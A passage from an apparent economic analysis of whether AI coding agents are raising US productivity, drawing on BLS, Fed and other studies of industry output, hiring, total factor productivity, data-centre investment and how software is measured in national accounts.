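| Scientific research and development | 25% | 3.5% |
| Banking | 9% | 3.5% |

About 46% of coders work in industries where fewer than 9% of the staff are coders. If agents make these coders more productive, productivity across the whole industry rises by much less. At a bank where 9% of the staff are coders, if each coder gets 30% more done, that is equivalent to adding less than 3% more staff.

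The household survey behind the table probably undercounts software publishing. It implies that the industry has about 190,000 workers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) gives 655,000 for 2025. Growth since 2022 can't explain the gap, so the survey probably records many software publishers' employees under computer systems design. Even with 655,000 workers and the same proportion of coders, software publishing would employ only about 4% of the country's coders.

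### A surge in the information sector

Output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). In the whole economy it rose by 2.2%. Since 2010, output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7% a year in the sector and 1.2% in the economy, so the sector's latest rise was about 6 points above its average.

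The sector has only 1.8% of US jobs, but those jobs produce a lot. At the start of 2024, its value added per worker was about $585,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars, four times the national average. That implies about 7% of national output. The share at current prices, which is the right weight here, is somewhat lower, because prices in the sector have risen less than elsewhere. With a share of 6%, the rough contribution to national growth is:

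- in the latest year: 0.06 × 13.7% = 0.82 percentage points
- in an average year: 0.06 × 7.7% = 0.46 percentage points

The difference is 0.36 points, or between 0.3 and 0.4 if the share is from 5% to 7%. National output per worker grew about 0.95 points faster than its long-run average, so this small sector would account for more than a third of the improvement.

Hulten's rule gives a gain of about that size if software work becomes 35% cheaper over three years and firms make all the resulting investment. Coding agents could therefore explain the surge under plausible assumptions about how good they are, but several other things could also explain it.

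The comparison is also less precise than it looks, because the St. Louis Fed divides the sector's output by payroll jobs but the economy's output by employment from a household survey. The two sources can diverge. Crane and Soto note that between March 2023 and March 2024, employment grew by 0.3% in the household survey and 1.2% in the payroll survey. An error of that size is small relative to 13.7% but large relative to 2.2%.

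### Other explanations for the surge

Some of the growth comes from selling AI. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown so fast that they now make up "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. Suppose the information sector has 3 million workers who each produce $600,000 a year, and AI developers and the data centres that serve them contribute another $60 billion of value added and 10,000 workers. Output per worker in the sector would rise by 3%, half of the unusual growth, even if nobody else worked any differently.

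Sales of AI services are real output, but they can overstate the national gain. If an American insurer pays $1 million for AI services and gets nothing useful from them, value added rises in the information industry and falls by the same amount in insurance. The national total rises only if the customers benefit from the services, or if they are households or foreigners.

Data centres also raise output per worker because they contain expensive equipment and need few staff. Output per hour in the information sector rose by 5.3% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). More capital per hour contributed 3.1 percentage points of that growth and more purchased services 1.2 points. Total factor productivity contributed only 0.8 points, less than half its average of 1.8% a year since 2019. If the surge in 2026 has the same composition,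 most of it comes from equipment. The Bureau revised its 2024 industry figures in March 2026 to include new employment data (*Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026).

Job cuts would also raise output per worker. A sector whose output grows by 10% while its jobs fall by 3.3% has the same 13.7% gain in output per worker as one whose output grows by 13.7% with no change in jobs, but it adds 0.6 percentage points to national output growth instead of 0.82. The measured gain also depends on how statisticians adjust for price changes, which is difficult for software.

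Much of the information sector has little to do with software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate figures for the different parts of the sector, but only up to 2025.

| Growth in output per hour | 2025 | 2019–2025, per year | 1987–2025, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 12.9% | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| Wireless telecoms | 8.8% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| Radio and television broadcasting | 5.8% | 6.6% | 2.9% |
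| Newspaper publishers | 4.4% | 1.1% | −0.2% |
| Cable and subscription programming | −1.0% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Wired telecoms | −10.8% | −2.9% | 2.7% |

Labour productivity at wireless companies grew by an average of nearly 11% a year for almost four decades, mostly without generative AI. Growth above 10% in an industry whose product improves quickly is therefore not by itself a sign of AI.

### Software publishers' sales and hours

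Software publishers had the largest labour productivity gain in 2025 of the 30 service industries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered. The gain was three times the industry's average since 2019, but only about 3 percentage points above its average since 1987. The comparison with recent years is more relevant, since the industry was tiny in 1987.

About four-fifths of the acceleration in publishers' output per hour in 2025 came from publishers no longer adding staff time. From 2019 to 2024, their output grew by about 10.3% a year and their hours by about 7.3%, so output per hour rose by 2.8% a year. In 2025, output grew by 12.1%, only slightly faster than before, but hours fell by 0.7%.

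Coding agents could produce this pattern if publishers used them to develop as much software as before without hiring more people. But a publisher's sales in a given year come largely from programs that its staff wrote earlier. If it stops hiring for any reason, such as higher interest rates, its output per hour rises immediately, and it loses sales only later, from the products it didn't develop. Figures for a single year therefore can't show whether a company has become more efficient or is relying on sales of older software.

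Under the Bureau's method, measured productivity can also rise without any gain in efficiency. The Bureau counts sales outside the industry as output and doesn't subtract what publishers buy. If a publisher replaces ten employees with an outside contractor, it has the same sales but fewer employee hours, so its measured productivity rises.

AI developers matter even more here than in the whole information sector. If, for example, their share of the industry's output rose from 2% to 6% during 2025, they would have contributed 4.7 percentage points of its 12.1% growth. The rest of the industry's output would have grown by about 7.5%, less than in a typical recent year.

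Publishers' pay per hour rose by 11.9% in 2025, almost as much as output per hour did. This could mean that senior staff made up a larger share of the workforce, or that companies paid larger bonuses. The Bureau does not adjust these industry figures for changes in skill and experience, so a shift from junior to senior staff would appear as higher productivity.

Even if the whole improvement were real, it would directly add only about 0.2 percentage points to national growth, because software is about 2% of GDP and publishers' output per hour grew about 10 points faster than in the previous five years. That is more than a quarter of the 0.7-point pickup in national growth, but the improvement came in 2025, about three years after the pickup began.

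The annual release has no figure for computer systems design, which employs far more programmers. In the wider professional and technical services sector, which also includes lawyers, engineers and accountants, output per hour rose by 3.1% in 2024 and TFP by 1.2%. The sector's TFP had grown by an average of 2.5% a year since 2019, so TFP growth was slowing in the last full year before supervised agents arrived.

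### Slower hiring of programmers

Hiring also slowed outside publishing. Crane and Soto tested whether growth in the employment of coders changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before the release and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% to roughly zero.

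Part of the slowdown in coders' employment growth could come from the industries they work in rather than from their occupation. A software company that loses customers hires fewer programmers, but also fewer accountants. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had remained the same share of each industry's staff. If the number of other staff in an industry grows by 2% and the number of coders stays the same, the two-point gap is specific to coders. After this correction, annual growth in coders' employment was still about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT.

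The correction cannot remove a shock that affected only programmers, such as the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing also fits poorly with an AI explanation, because language models were poor at writing code in 2022. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared. The slowdown that Crane and Soto found remains when 2022 and 2023 are dropped from the data, which makes the exact starting date less important but does not identify the cause.

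According to SIEPR, online job advertisements for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. This is hard to reconcile with agents simply replacing programmers, but it is consistent with cheaper software raising demand for programmers.

Coders are 3.7% of workers, so if slower hiring leaves 3% fewer coders each year than there would have been, the shortfall is about 0.11% of the workforce. If firms still produced as much as they would have with the additional coders, and those people did not work elsewhere, the direct effect would be to raise national output per worker by about 0.1% a year. If they took other jobs, the gain would be whatever they produced there.

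Employment of young software developers has fallen since 2022, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown (SIEPR). With additional controls, the decline among entry-level workers becomes notable only in 2024 (SIEPR). A firm that hires fewer beginners may raise its average output per hour now but have fewer experienced programmers in ten years.

### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

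Comparing many industries is a broader test than studying software alone. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, compares output per hour from late 2022 to mid-2025 with the 2010s. It calculates each industry's contribution to national growth by multiplying the industry's productivity growth by its share of value added.

The pickup in productivity growth came from a narrow set of industries. Retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed the most in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked detailed industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added them up in that order. The running total did not rise above zero until it covered about 64% of the economy's value added. Many industries in that 64% became more productive, but declines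 in others cancelled out their gains. The remaining 36% supplied all of the net growth, about 2.5% a year, and growth was more concentrated than in the 2010s.

Some of the detail suggests that software explains the gains. In the information sector, the gains shifted from broadcasting and telecoms towards data processing and publishing. In professional services, they were concentrated in computer systems design and a mixed group of other business services. However, retail and real estate were also among the leading contributors, and the contributions of mining and nondurable manufacturing went from small or negative to clearly positive.

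Çakır Melek and Miller compared industries' growth from late 2023 with the share of firms in each that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Industries with adoption 10 percentage points higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

A two-point difference is too large to be mainly an effect of AI. If AI caused all of it and firms were of equal size, 10% of an industry's firms would have to raise the industry's growth by 2 points, so each would need to gain 20% a year. Larger firms adopt AI more often, so the gain needed is lower, but it would still be several times the 1.8% that financial executives reported for 2025. More likely, industries such as information were already growing quickly and were also quick to adopt AI.

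Subtracting each industry's earlier record removes much of this problem. When Çakır Melek and Miller compared AI adoption with the change in each industry's contribution since the 2010s, adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than information's, although AI use was less common in manufacturing. This result is more relevant to the national pickup, but it is not a sensitive test of AI's effect, because even a dramatic improvement in a small industry changes its contribution very little.

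Li reached a similar result with later data. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Between 2024 and 2025, professional services contributed more to national productivity growth than they did from 2006 to 2019, and the increase was larger than in other industries. The contributions of information, finance and education did not grow faster than before.

### Reconciling the three Fed comparisons

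The St. Louis figures show that labour productivity rose sharply in the information sector, while Li finds no increase in the sector's contribution to productivity across the economy. The two comparisons cover different periods and measure different things.

| | St. Louis Fed | Çakır Melek and Miller | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent period | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Late 2022 to mid-2025 | 2024–2025 |
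| Earlier period | 2010–2026 average | 2010–2019 | 2006–2019 |
| Main comparison | Growth rate of one sector | Growth rates and contributions | Contributions |

An industry can grow quickly without contributing more to overall growth than it used to. One that makes up 6% of output and grows by 7.7% every year contributed 0.46 percentage points in the 2010s and contributes the same now. It explains none of the pickup, even if it ranks high for growth and many of its firms use AI. To explain any of it, the industry has to grow faster than before or become a larger part of the economy.

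The periods the studies cover matter at least as much. Çakır Melek and Miller's data end only months after supervised coding agents arrived. Li's data include the rest of 2025, but Li averages it with 2024. Only the St. Louis comparison covers the first half of 2026, when agents were better and more widely used. Either a recent effect of coding agents or a recent jump in AI developers' sales would produce this sequence of results.

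The mix of industries within the information sector also helps to explain the difference, because a large change in one industry may not show in the sector total. In 2025, output per hour rose by 12.9% at software publishers, which employ about 655,000 people, but fell by 4.3% in telecoms, which employs about 520,000.

Comparing countries might help separate the effects of AI from American circumstances, since firms elsewhere can buy the same agents. The OECD's *Productivity patterns across industries* finds that productivity growth varied more between countries in information and communication services than in manufacturing. It suggests differences in investment, regulation and the labour market as possible reasons. In Luxembourg, for instance, firms appear to have kept workers they did not need. With so many local influences, a surge in one country's information sector is weak evidence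 about the effect of AI agents, which are available in the other countries too.

### Gains outside the software industries

Some of the largest productivity gains in 2025 were outside the industries that write software. Output per hour rose by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Releases*. It rose in 35 of 46 detailed trade industries, but in only half of the 30 service industries and 41 of the 85 industries in manufacturing and mining. Wholesalers and retailers use a great deal of software, so agents may have helped them indirectly, but better warehouses or stronger demand may also have raised their productivity.

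Banking is a more informative case, because banks employ many programmers and their own software is central to their work. Commercial banks' output per hour rose by 3.2% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.5% a year since 2019 and 2.6% a year since 1987. Agents may have contributed to the faster growth in 2025, but banks' productivity had often grown this fast before.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test of whether industries have become more efficient. In 2024, the technology group in the Bureau's accounts contributed about 0.3 percentage points to TFP growth in private business, the same as in 2019, before generative AI. The group includes computer systems design, data processing, telecoms and computer manufacturing, but not software publishing, which the Bureau counts with other services.

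TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to the Bureau's report of 20 November 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. In 2024 it had risen in 13 of 21. National TFP growth also slowed, from 1.5% to 0.8%. A gain in software publishing alone might not show up in these totals, because software publishing is only part of a major industry. But if agents had already made programmers in banks, factories and shops much more productive, and their employers had turned the extra code into output, TFP should have risen in more industries in 2025 than in 2024.

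## What national productivity statistics show

US output per hour has grown about a percentage point a year faster since early 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022. Most of that improvement came before companies had capable coding agents, and little of it was growth in total factor productivity (TFP). But the official figures vary too much to rule out that agents have contributed as much as theory predicts.

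### The latest quarter and its margin of error

US nonfarm labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 5 November. Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Manufacturers' output per hour rose at a rate of only 0.3%, Newsroom America reported, so nearly all of the gain came from other industries.

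First estimates often change a good deal. The table compares two official estimates of annualised growth for each of four recent quarters.

| Quarter | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 0.8 points |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.3 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.0 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.7 points |

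Errors in productivity figures can come from either output or hours worked. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* and *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which repeat releases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, give the two estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025. Both show hours falling by 0.2%, but one shows output growing by 1.5% and the other by 2.6%. In March 2026, the Bureau lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth.

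Professional forecasters are no better at predicting these numbers. Just before the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, their predictions ranged from 1.0% to 5.4%, according to CME Group's *US*.

Growth over a full year is steadier than quarterly growth. If a later estimate lowered the latest quarter from 3.6% to 2.9%, growth over the year would fall by less than 0.2 points, from 2.1% to about 1.9%. The yearly figure still depends on which quarters it includes. The year to the third quarter of 2026 excludes the exceptional 5.2% quarter just before it. The year to the fourth quarter of 2025 included that quarter, and growth was 2.5% or 2.8%, depending on the estimate.

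### How large the pickup is

Longer periods give a clearer picture. In the business sector, which also includes farms, Li compares growth since 2023 with two earlier periods.

| Average per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Contribution of capital and utilisation | – | about 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| TFP growth, without utilisation | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

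Recent labour productivity growth is one percentage point above the 2005–2022 average, but well below the rate during the boom that accompanied the spread of personal computers and the internet.

The size of the pickup depends on the starting date. The Productivity Lab, a British research site, calculated that US output per hour grew by an average of 2.0% a year from the end of 2019, just before the pandemic, to the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.3% a year if measured from early 2021. Haver's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports growth of 2.7% a year since the beginning of 2023.

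These figures are consistent only if output per hour fell by about 1% between early 2021 and early 2023. Average growth measured from 2023 therefore starts from a low point and includes some recovery. If productivity was 2% below its trend in early 2023 and had returned to it by mid-2026, the recovery alone would have added about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

Averaging over the whole period since 2019 avoids most of this problem, because it includes the surge of 2020, the fall that followed and the recovery. After the March 2026 revisions, the Bureau put that average at 2.2% a year. This is still about 0.7 percentage points above the 2005–2022 rate, so the pickup is probably real, though smaller than it appears in the figures since 2023.

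### What the faster growth consists of

Capital and utilisation account for about 0.6 points of the one-point improvement in Li's figures, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.2. The remaining 0.2 points reflect changes in workforce skills and rounding. TFP played a much larger part in the 1996–2004 boom, when growth was 1.8 points higher than in 2005–2022 and TFP accounted for 1.5 of those points.

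Coding agents could account for more of the growth in labour productivity than the share attributed to total factor productivity (TFP), because the software that programmers write with them counts as capital. But if agents were making existing work much more efficient across many industries, TFP should be growing faster than 0.7% a year.

The most recent figures are even weaker. Quarterly data from the San Francisco Fed allow a similar breakdown for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

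| | Contribution to growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Capital per hour and workforce skills | 0.9 points |
| Utilisation | 1.5 points |
| TFP, without utilisation | −0.4 points |
| Total | 2.0% |

Three-quarters of the year's growth came from firms using their existing workers and machines more intensively. They cannot keep increasing that intensity for long, because staff get tired and machines need maintenance.

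TFP growth also weakened over the year. Utilisation-adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.30% in the fourth, then fell at annual rates of more than 2% in both of the first two quarters of 2026. Companies were using coding agents much more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

These data and Li's averages allow a rough before-and-after comparison. From early 2023 to mid-2025, output per hour grew by about 2.7% a year and adjusted TFP by about 1.2%. Over the following year, output per hour grew by 2.0% and adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. If coding agents were the main influence on national productivity, growth should have risen in the second period.

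The adjustment for utilisation is uncertain because nobody measures effort directly. The San Francisco Fed uses a method developed by Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball, which infers effort mainly from hours per worker, since firms that need more from their staff usually ask them to work both longer and harder. However, firms may also lengthen hours because they can't find new workers or don't want to commit to hiring them, and the method could then overstate effort. If it overstated the rise in utilisation by a third, adjusted TFP would have grown by about 0.1% over the year instead of falling, which would still be a poor result.

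### The argument over 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the productivity take-off had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that his evidence was a revision to the employment figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of the jobs the US economy added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters were tracking fourth-quarter growth in gross domestic product at 3.7%. Strong output growth with few new workers implies high productivity growth, which Brynjolfsson put at roughly 2.7% for 2025.

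The revision removed 403,000 of about 160 million US payroll jobs, which raises output per worker by only 0.25%. The argument from output also weakened soon afterwards, when the Bureau's fourth-quarter estimates put growth in business output at 2.6% or 1.5%.

The official productivity figures partly support Brynjolfsson's 2.7% growth figure. Output per hour grew by 2.5% or 2.8% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, but its average for all of 2025 was 2.1% or 2.2% higher than its 2024 average. That annual growth is about 0.7 or 0.8 points above the 1.4% he gives as the norm for the past decade, while his 2.7% is 1.3 points above it.

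Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He found no sign of it in statistics on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large listed companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Profit margins are a weak test, since competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers. Slok also acknowledged that the gains might take time to appear.

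Slok and Brynjolfsson disagree less about how fast productivity grew than about what caused it. A growth rate of 2.7% is compatible with Slok's position if AI contributed little to it. Brynjolfsson also described a small group of heavy users who take hours to finish work that used to take weeks, but their gains are not evidence about the national figure.

Output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics concluded that AI was contributing a great deal. The St. Louis Fed has since found an even faster rise in output per worker in the information sector, though sales of AI services and new data centres may explain much of it.

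Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Over the next two, the first and second quarters of 2026, output per hour in the business sector grew at annual rates of only 0.1% and 1.2%, according to San Francisco Fed data. Growth was much stronger in the third quarter, but one good quarter is not yet sustained growth.

Most other assessments from 2026 are closer to Slok's. In a March research note, the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two particular uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board economists who judged the effect small so far, did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. However, they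 think large and persistent effects are likely, and that productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use AI.

In November, Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, compared AI with earlier technologies using a chart of ten-year average productivity growth (Daly 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*). The chart shows a large rise from electrification and a smaller one from the internet. She said AI's effect "doesn't look quite there" compared with electrification. But a ten-year average could hardly show a large effect from AI yet. If growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% and stays there for three years, the average reaches only 1.8%.

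### When the pickup began

Haver dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released and two years before supervised coding agents arrived. Output per hour grew faster in 2024, at 2.7% (Marketplace, 2025), than in 2025, the year agents arrived, when it grew by 2.1% or 2.2%. Growth was very strong in the third quarter of 2025, but The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* notes that it had last been that fast in the third quarter of 2023.

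Coding agents therefore didn't start the pickup, but they may have helped sustain it if whatever raised growth in 2023 has since faded. For example, if output per hour would have grown by 1.7% in the past year without agents, and agents added 0.3 percentage points, growth would match the 2.0% in the San Francisco Fed's data.

Hulten's rule also gives a contribution of about 0.3 points for a 30% saving on all software work over three years, once firms have made the extra investment. Quarterly productivity growth ranged from 0.1% to 4.6% within the year to mid-2026, which is too much variation for an addition of 0.3 points to be visible. National data are therefore good evidence against a very large effect from agents, such as an extra two points a year, but almost no evidence about a modest one.

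### Weak hiring

Job growth has slowed since 2024. Li reports that employers added an average of 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July 2026, or about 0.3% a year. In 2024 they added 1.46 million, or about 0.9%. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that slow labour force growth was holding down total hours while output rose, which pointed to stronger productivity.

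Slower growth in hours normally slows growth in output too, but it raises output per hour if it leaves each worker with more equipment. With capital receiving 35% of income and growing at an unchanged rate, a slowdown of 0.6 percentage points in hours adds about 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.2 points to growth in output per hour. The effect is larger if employers mainly stop hiring beginners, who produce less than average, or if existing staff work harder to make up for the unfilled jobs.

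When few people change jobs, productivity can also suffer, because more workers stay in jobs where they produce less than they could. Nicole Cervi, an economist at the bank Wells Fargo, pointed out in the same report that people who change jobs are often looking for a better fit for their skills.

Weak hiring probably helped raise productivity in 2025 and 2026, but it also came too late to explain the growth of 2023 and 2024. Agents might be one reason for the weak hiring, if companies are using them instead of recruiting programmers, but programmers are too small a share of the workforce for that to explain most of the hiring slowdown.

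### The data-centre boom

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much spending on data centres has raised national output. He compared the actual economy with a simulated one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the additional spending went on imports. When an American company buys a $10 million rack of imported computers, investment and imports both rise by $10 million, so GDP does not change. Higher interest rates also reduced other spending in the simulation, and the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brought the effect to about 0.6%.

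In the simulation, the spending boom raised productivity less than GDP because more people had jobs. Unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower with both effects included, so output per worker would have been about 0.3% higher, or a little over 0.1 points a year since the boom began in mid-2024. The boom therefore explains very little of the pickup, though Furman's model is only one way to estimate its contribution.

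His simulation deliberately leaves out what the computers produce once they are running. A rough calculation suggests that this output matters more than the effects he includes. Suppose the additional spending had created equipment worth 1.5% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and that this equipment must earn 30% of its price each year to cover rapid depreciation and a normal profit. In growth accounting, its contribution would then be 0.45% of GDP, or about 0.2 percentage points a year of capital deepening.

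Crediting capital this way assumes that the equipment is already generating output. If a company has filled a data centre with chips but has few paying customers, capital has grown but output hasn't, which lowers measured TFP. This could explain part of the fall in adjusted TFP over the past year, and TFP would recover if customers arrived later.

Meanwhile, private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on factories, offices and warehouses dropped sharply. Workers in those industries will have less new equipment than they otherwise would, which offsets some of the capital deepening from AI.

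Furman believes that AI is beginning to produce a small direct increase in productivity, though he says the signs are faint and debatable.

### Inventories, new firms and demand

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton attributes most of the improvement on the previous quarter to inventories, goods that firms have produced but not yet sold. These goods count as output and the time spent making them counts as hours worked, so a rise in inventories does not directly distort productivity, but it makes the quarter a poor guide to the next one. Firms with full warehouses can meet later orders from stock, and they usually cut production before staff, which lowers output per hour.

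New firms are a possible cause that fits the timing better. In a speech in early 2025, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee listed several explanations for the productivity surge, including that newly founded businesses are more productive than older ones. Goolsbee (2025) noted that this would raise productivity only once, whereas a new technology could sustain the surge by spreading from industry to industry. He said economists at the time doubted the AI explanation mainly because too few firms had adopted AI.

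Inflation provides some evidence on whether demand or efficiency is behind recent growth. If firms could produce more from the same resources, this should put downward pressure on prices. Consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to July 2026 on the measure the Federal Reserve targets, and by 3.3% excluding food and energy (Li's figures). High inflation and rising utilisation are consistent with demand pushing against existing capacity. They do not rule out a productivity gain, since prices might have risen even faster without one.

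Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said on 13 November that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", though the size and timing were uncertain (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). Six days later he told a conference in Brazil that the AI build-out was raising demand and inflation, and that productivity gains could ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026).

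### What a comparison with Europe can show

Firms in the United Kingdom and the euro area can buy the same coding agents as American firms. If agents had caused the American pickup, productivity growth should also have risen in Europe, by an amount that depends on how much people there use them.

*Mind the Gap*, a survey covering generative AI in general, found that the share of working hours saved in Europe was about 60% of the share saved in the US. If AI had caused the whole one-point rise in US growth, European growth should have risen by around 0.6 points a year.

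The same survey implies that AI plays a much smaller role in the gap between the two economies. Greater use would have added only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to the US lead since ChatGPT's release, and coding agents would account for only part of that. US productivity was already growing faster than in many comparable countries before these tools existed, helped by heavy spending on research and because new firms can grow and workers can change jobs easily. Differences in AI use therefore can't fully explain a gap of more than a few tenths of a point a year between American and European growth.

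## What official statistics can miss or misplace

A productivity gain appears in the official figures only if statisticians record the extra output and measure its price correctly. Both are difficult for software, because firms write many programs that they never sell, and the programs they do sell change so often that this year's price is hard to compare with last year's. Some of the gain from coding agents could therefore be missing from the figures or appear in the wrong place.

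### Programs that firms write for themselves

An insurer that writes its own claims-handling program produces something valuable that it doesn't sell. Statisticians call such programs own-account software and count them as investment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP figures, values this software at what it cost to make. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its methods handbook, that cost consists of employees' pay, purchased inputs and the use of equipment. To estimate wages, BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wage rate and halves the result, because it assumes they spend only about half their time on new or improved programs.

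Suppose the claims program takes 2,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, and a $10,000 coding agent then halves the hours. Recorded investment falls from $200,000 to $110,000, although the insurer gets the same program. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to find the quantity produced, so the index determines whether the gain appears.

| | Without the agent | With the agent, price index unchanged | With the agent, price index down 45% |
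|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded spending | $200,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Recorded real investment | $200,000 | $110,000 | $200,000 |
| Real investment minus the agent's cost | $200,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| The same, per hour | $100 | $100 | $190 |

With an unchanged price index, a 90% rise in productivity disappears completely.

Official statistics can also miss the gain if the insurer keeps all its programmers and they use the saved time to write a second program. Their pay stays the same, so BEA records the same investment as before, even though the insurer now has twice as much new software.

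BEA's quarterly estimates are even less direct, because BEA extrapolates them from employment in four industries, including software publishing and computer systems design. If agents lead those industries to hire fewer people, recorded investment in own-account software weakens for the whole economy, including banks and hospitals. Annual data on programmers' pay later replace the quarterly estimates, but these data also measure what firms spent rather than the software they produced.

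The price index could correct all this if it fell as programming became cheaper. In its original method, BEA assumed that firms had little chance to get better at writing their own software, because each program was usually a one-off (*Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*, 2000). The official price of businesses' own-account software rose by 4.1% a year between 1959 and 1998, while the price of packaged software, meaning standard programs sold to many customers, fell by about 10% a year.

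BEA has since switched to pricing own-account software with its index for custom software, which suppliers write to order. That index is a weighted average of packaged-software prices and the cost of programmers' wages and other inputs, adjusted for rising productivity. The adjustment comes mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of multifactor productivity, another name for TFP, and not from any measurement of how much programmers get done.

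This example gives the two parts equal weight and treats wages as the only input cost. If packaged software gets 2% cheaper, wages rise by 4% and TFP grows by 1%, the index rises by 0.5 × (−2%) + 0.5 × (4% − 1%) = 0.5%. If agents also cut the cost of writing a program by 30% that year, the index still rises by 0.5%, unless packaged software prices or TFP change as a result.

The amounts involved are fairly small. Businesses invested $97.4 billion in own-account software in 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. That is about 0.3% of GDP. If, after three years, firms were getting twice as much software for the same money and the price index had not moved, the figures would miss output worth 0.3% of GDP, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

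The same error can raise recorded TFP later. When the insurer uses its new program to process more claims, the additional claims count as output, but the accounts understate the software used to process them. Growth accounting then counts some of the gain from capital deepening as TFP growth.

### How price indexes adjust for better software

Statisticians usually measure price changes with the matched-model method, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. It works badly when a product keeps changing. If a program's price rises by 10% and the new version is 10% more useful, customers get as much for their money as before. A hedonic index is meant to account for such improvements by estimating from market prices what each feature is worth.

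For packaged software, BEA starts with the prices that software publishers receive, excluding games, and adjusts them using studies that compared hedonic indexes with matched-model ones. This correction is sensible for ordinary improvement, but it will be too small if AI is improving programs faster than they improved in the years those studies covered.

Recorded software prices have not fallen much lately. In FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, custom software prices fell by 0.6% between 2022 and 2024. Packaged software prices, in another FRED series with the same title, rose by 2.3% in 2024. Both series end before agents were in wide use.

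The effect of a wrong price index on output is easy to estimate:

growth missed ≈ software's share of GDP × yearly error in the price index

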